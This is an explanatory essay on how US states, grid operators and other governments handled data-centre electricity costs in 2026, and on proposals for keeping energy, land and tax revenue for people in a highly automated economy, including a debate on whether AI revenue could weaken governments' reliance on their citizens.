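Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power even after their work lost its value, because the ability to cause destruction might remain widespread. A worker nobody needed could still threaten to release a virus. They hope societies can find a less dangerous way to spread power. Jan Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state that took the threat seriously would also have reason to want fewer people, or to watch them more closely.

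## Can governments keep resources for human uses?

Governments can still tax data centre owners, set their electricity rates and refuse them permission to build, however concentrated ownership becomes. American governments did this much more in 2026, mostly because voters were angry about electricity bills. Proposals for a more automated economy go further by reserving energy or land for people, taxing machines, or giving citizens shares in AI companies.

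### A pledge without a penalty

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised at the White House that their data centres would not raise household electricity bills. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, signatories agree to build or buy new power supply, pay for the lines and upgrades they need, and keep paying for that infrastructure even if they don't use it. xAI also said it would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main supply for its supercomputer, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

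In July Donald Trump announced that about 200 organisations and 23 Republican governors had signed his ratepayer protection pledge, according to The Guardian's *Environmentalists are rolling their eyes at Trump’s “ratepayer protection pledge”* (2026). More than 300 organisations have now signed.

AARP, which represents older Americans, points out that a governor's signature on a pledge cannot change an electricity rate, so the protection has to appear in a law, an approved rate, a contract or a regulator's order. Latitude Media's *Big tech pledged to pay for their power* notes that nobody audits the promises. A Senate bill would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they require. But it needs 60 votes just to open debate, and Republicans hold 53 seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

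### Special rates for very large customers

A utility can enforce a similar promise through a large-load tariff, a set of prices and conditions that a state regulator approves for very large customers. Suppose a data centre asks for 200 megawatts, and the utility spends $40 million a year on equipment to supply it. The utility plans to recover this through charges on the electricity the centre uses. If the centre uses only 80 megawatts, it pays $16 million and other customers pay the remaining $24 million. If the tariff requires the centre to pay for at least 85 per cent of what it asked for, it pays $34 million and other customers pay $6 million. The utility can also demand a deposit in case the owner goes bankrupt.

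In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a rule requiring new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Developers had requested more than 30 gigawatts from AEP Ohio before the rule, and requests fell to about 13 gigawatts afterwards. Many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative, so the rule made it less likely that other customers would pay for unused equipment, though some developers may have taken real projects to other states.

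Georgia's regulator reviews contracts one at a time. In August its staff approved one for an OpenAI data centre that will need about as much power as three large nuclear reactors, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). Georgia Power agreed not to charge other customers for lost revenue if OpenAI leaves early. It also promised $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the average household bill from 2029 to 2031. Bills may still rise, because the company promised only that they would be $15 lower than they otherwise would have been. That will be hard to check, since nobody can observe what they would have been.

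Even under a strict tariff, a data centre in PJM's region can pay in full for its own capacity and still raise the price other customers pay for theirs, because every power station receives the same auction price. Preventing this requires new supply or lower demand at peak times.

### PJM's emergency purchase

PJM is trying to add supply through a one-time purchase from new power stations and other new sources. Trump and a bipartisan group of governors proposed it in January, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Biggest U.S. grid to launch emergency power auction for AI boom*. PJM's ordinary auctions cover a single year, too short to reassure developers who have to borrow for decades. The emergency purchase would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, about 70 per cent more than the price in July.

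PJM originally planned to divide the cost among local areas by their expected growth in demand, and then among all the electricity suppliers in each area. If data centres accounted for all of an area's growth but only a tenth of its total demand, other customers' suppliers would pay nine tenths of the area's bill. On 29 September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly over how PJM would divide the cost. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* explains that FERC was worried PJM's measure of growth would miss large customers already included in its baseline forecast. Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy then told FERC that large customers, not households, must pay.

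PJM filed a new version on 29 October. Areas would now pay based on the growth in large customers' demand between summer 2026 and 2028/29, and bidding would open in March 2027 (PJM, 2026). This comes closer to charging whoever caused the shortage. But PJM would still bill electricity suppliers, and states would have to make sure suppliers passed the cost on to data centres.

*Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant*, from The Energy News Beat, estimates that the purchase could cost up to about $1.4 billion a year. Maryland's consumer advocate calculated that if households paid the full cost of the first version, it could add up to $10.63 a month to their bills in one part of the state and 39 cents around Baltimore, as Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

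*PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have cut their forecasts of large customers' demand, and that analysts at Jefferies think PJM may need as little as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800. At the maximum average price, 630 megawatts would cost about $128 million a year. The lower forecasts also support the Maryland advocate's complaint in 2025 that the forecasts were too high.

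PJM has also asked FERC to let it cut power to some new data centres before households during a shortage. The rule would cover new sites of 50 megawatts or more that don't bring their own supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. PJM plans to stop buying capacity for such sites, starting with the auction for 2029/30. Keeping that demand out of the auction could lower the price for everyone else and reduce household bills more than the White House pledge would. PJM cannot switch off individual sites, so it would depend on utilities and state governments to carry out the power cuts.

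### Pauses, bans and the midterm elections

Texas has slowed new connections to its power grid. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped giving sites of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. In September Abbott halted environmental permits. The state had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause. In August the queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record peak demand. ERCOT has since excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study and placed only 66 gigawatts in the top tier.

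In July, New York became the first state to pause new large data centres for up to a year while it writes rules on energy and the environment. The largest data centres were already being built elsewhere, according to AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar ban because it would have blocked a project in a town that was struggling after its mill closed.

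Public opposition was growing quickly by then. The share of Wisconsin voters who thought data centres' costs outweighed their benefits rose from 55 to 70 per cent in six months, as Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* reports. In the elections of 3 November, Democrats who wanted to pause or restrict data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). Voters approved 44 local restrictions, and only one community, in North Dakota, voted in favour of data centres, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

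Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Greg Abbott, becomes governor of Texas on 19 January and wants to stop data centre approvals until the legislature passes protections for households. The pause may have little effect on projects that already have permits. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that about 25 gigawatts of projects are under construction in the state.

Data centres did not decide these elections by themselves. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but the subject came last of five issues. Opposition crossed party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, even though they mainly voted for Republican candidates.

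### Ireland's connection rules

Ireland has been restricting data centres for longer. Data centres used 5 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024, more than all urban homes combined. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to favour data centres that could generate their own power or were outside crowded parts of the grid, and new connections around Dublin almost stopped.

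A policy introduced in December 2025 requires a new data centre to provide power stations or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand and that take part in the wholesale market. The data centre must also match at least 80 per cent of its yearly electricity use with additional renewable power generated in Ireland, but has six years to reach that level.

The 2021 rules slowed new connections, but data centres' share of electricity use still rose from 14 per cent that year to 22 per cent in 2024, because operators were filling sites that already had connection agreements. Other developers asked for gas connections to generate their own power. Irish household electricity prices remained among the highest in the European Union, partly because the country relies heavily on gas.

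### Have bills fallen, or have projects moved?

There is still no good estimate of how much pledges, special tariffs or bans have saved households. The clearest saving comes from PJM's price cap. PJM estimated by simulation that the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, compared with $16.4 billion with it, according to Phillips. But the cap makes building power stations less profitable, so customers may later lose part of the saving through higher prices or blackouts.

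Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk company Arbol, predicts that data centres will move to states with looser rules (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). He gives no data, and most American bans are too recent to provide any. Singapore's experience supports his prediction. The country stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built just across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, where capacity grew from almost nothing to hundreds of megawatts within a few years.

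Relocating a data centre helps the households left behind only if it moves to a different grid. A data centre that moves from Maryland to Ohio is still in PJM's region and still raises Maryland's capacity price. If it moves to Texas, Maryland households avoid that cost, but Texas households may face a new one.

### Reserving energy and land for people

In his 2024 essay arguing that people could keep well-paid jobs, Noah Smith suggested that governments could reserve energy and other resources for people if machines began to take too much. People's needs are modest compared with what a huge machine economy might use. At the 0.2 hectares per person in the earlier example, eight billion people would need 1.6 billion hectares, about as much as today's cropland or an eighth of the world's land outside Antarctica. If solar panels supplied 13 times present energy use, reserving today's amount for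 people would take 8 per cent of the total. Governments already reserve some land this way. China, for example, aims to keep at least 120 million hectares as farmland, whatever developers would pay for it.

A government would find it hard to reserve energy for human uses if data centre owners would pay much more for it. If households paid 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centre owners would pay 50, people could profit by running chips in their garages. A government could instead give everyone a yearly right to some energy and let them sell what they didn't use. Someone with a right to 20 kilowatt-hours a day who sold half of it at 50 cents would earn about $1,800 a year. The law would have to stop people from selling the right permanently, because they could otherwise lose it in a single bad year.

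The main weakness of the proposal is that countries compete with each other. If a limit holds one country's growth to 10 per cent a year while an equally large rival grows by 20 per cent, the rival's economy will be almost six times the size of the first country's after 20 years. A government that feared the rival's army would be tempted to drop the limit.

### Taxing machines

More than 80 per cent of American federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes in 2024, so a collapse in wages would also damage the government's finances. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour replacing those taxes with taxes on consumption, as long as people do most of the consuming. Companies would find it hard to avoid these taxes by moving a data centre abroad, because the tax depends on where the customer lives.

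Consumption taxes would raise too little if autonomous machines absorbed most of the output. The government would then have to tax the machines themselves, which Korinek and Lockwood treat as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Suppose machines worth $100 billion grow by 20 per cent a year, and the government takes a fraction h of their value each year. If the machines would have reinvested everything, then after t years:

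yearly revenue in billions of dollars = 100h × e^((0.20 − h)t)

A 10 per cent tax raises $10 billion a year at first, five times as much as a 2 per cent tax. But after about 20 years the lower tax raises as much each year as the higher one, and after 40 years it raises almost five times as much. The best rate therefore depends on how much people today care about the future.

A tax on computing would be easier to collect, since data centres are hard to hide. But a hospital that used AI to read scans would pay it as well as a firm that used AI to replace staff, and the tax would encourage companies to build elsewhere. Dozens of American states instead exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a 5 per cent rate, the exemption is worth $280 million on the equipment in the campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes, and about as much again each time the owner replaces it.

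Countries can agree not to undercut each other, but such agreements are fragile. More than 130 countries endorsed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinational companies in 2021. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from much of it.

Land can't move, so a tax on land rents avoids this weakness. If land receives 10 per cent of income, as in Barnett's example, taxing away all the rent would raise about 10 per cent of GDP, much less than the quarter or so that American governments collect now. In an economy ten times as large, the same tax would raise as much as today's entire GDP.

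### Publicly owned funds

A public fund could give citizens a share of AI companies' profits. Alaska has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a similar fund in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value, landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land, and every adult would receive a payment.

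After ten years, the fund would own about 22 per cent of each company. If the companies were worth $10 trillion and paid out 4 per cent of that each year, the fund would receive about $90 billion a year, or roughly $330 for each American adult. That is far too little to live on, but the amount would grow with the companies. A country without large AI companies could buy foreign shares, though it would need the money before the shares became too expensive.

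Such a fund would give the government a conflict of interest. A government that relied on dividends from AI companies would lose money whenever it restricted their data centres or taxed their profits. Future politicians could also spend the capital instead of leaving it to grow.

### Would a state that lives on AI need its people?

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think revenue from AI could weaken a government's reasons to serve its citizens, as oil revenue can. Most governments depend on taxes from a productive population, so they benefit from good schools and honest courts. A government funded by oil can pay its officials and army with money from wells that need few workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments also need people as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If machines did those jobs, a government would have less to fear from protests.

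Economists and political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. But oil countries may differ from others in many ways that also affect democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil from foreign companies and kept more of the money. If they are right, the danger from AI depends heavily on how much of its revenue goes to governments.

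Brazil provides a cleaner test because its rules give some towns large oil royalties simply for lying opposite an offshore field. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found in 2013 that towns with more oil money reported spending much more on areas such as housing and education, but residents' living conditions hardly improved.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when companies found its first large oilfield in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, invests the proceeds in a fund worth about $2 trillion, and aims over time to spend no more than the fund's expected return, currently 3 per cent a year. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the strong institutions it had before the oil.

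But Norwegians still work, and most of the national budget comes from revenue other than oil and gas, much of it taxes on their work and spending. Norway therefore doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people's labour. It could also tax oil at a high rate because oilfields can't move, whereas the owner of a data centre can put the next generation of chips in another country. Kuwait and Qatar are closer to the case that Drago and Laine fear. Oil and gas fund most government spending there, and citizens live well but have little political power. Most residents are foreign workers, who receive far less of the wealth.

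The midterm elections are evidence that American voters can still constrain the AI industry. Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development". He paused approvals before the election, but voters elected his opponent despite the industry's wealth and a president who strongly supports data centres. Drago and Laine could reply that governments still need people's work and taxes, so their theory predicts that voters will have influence now. Most of the new restrictions also concern where data centres go and who pays for their power, and would leave ownership of the machines unchanged.

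Loudoun County in Virginia already relies on data centres for more than a third of its general revenue, but this has not stopped it from restricting them. In March 2025, after years of complaints from neighbours, the county ended developers' automatic right to build data centres in some areas. It has also cut property tax rates for residents. However, Loudoun's leaders face elections under rules they don't control, and unhappy residents can move to the next county. A national government that no longer needed its citizens would be much harder to leave, and it could try to change the election rules.
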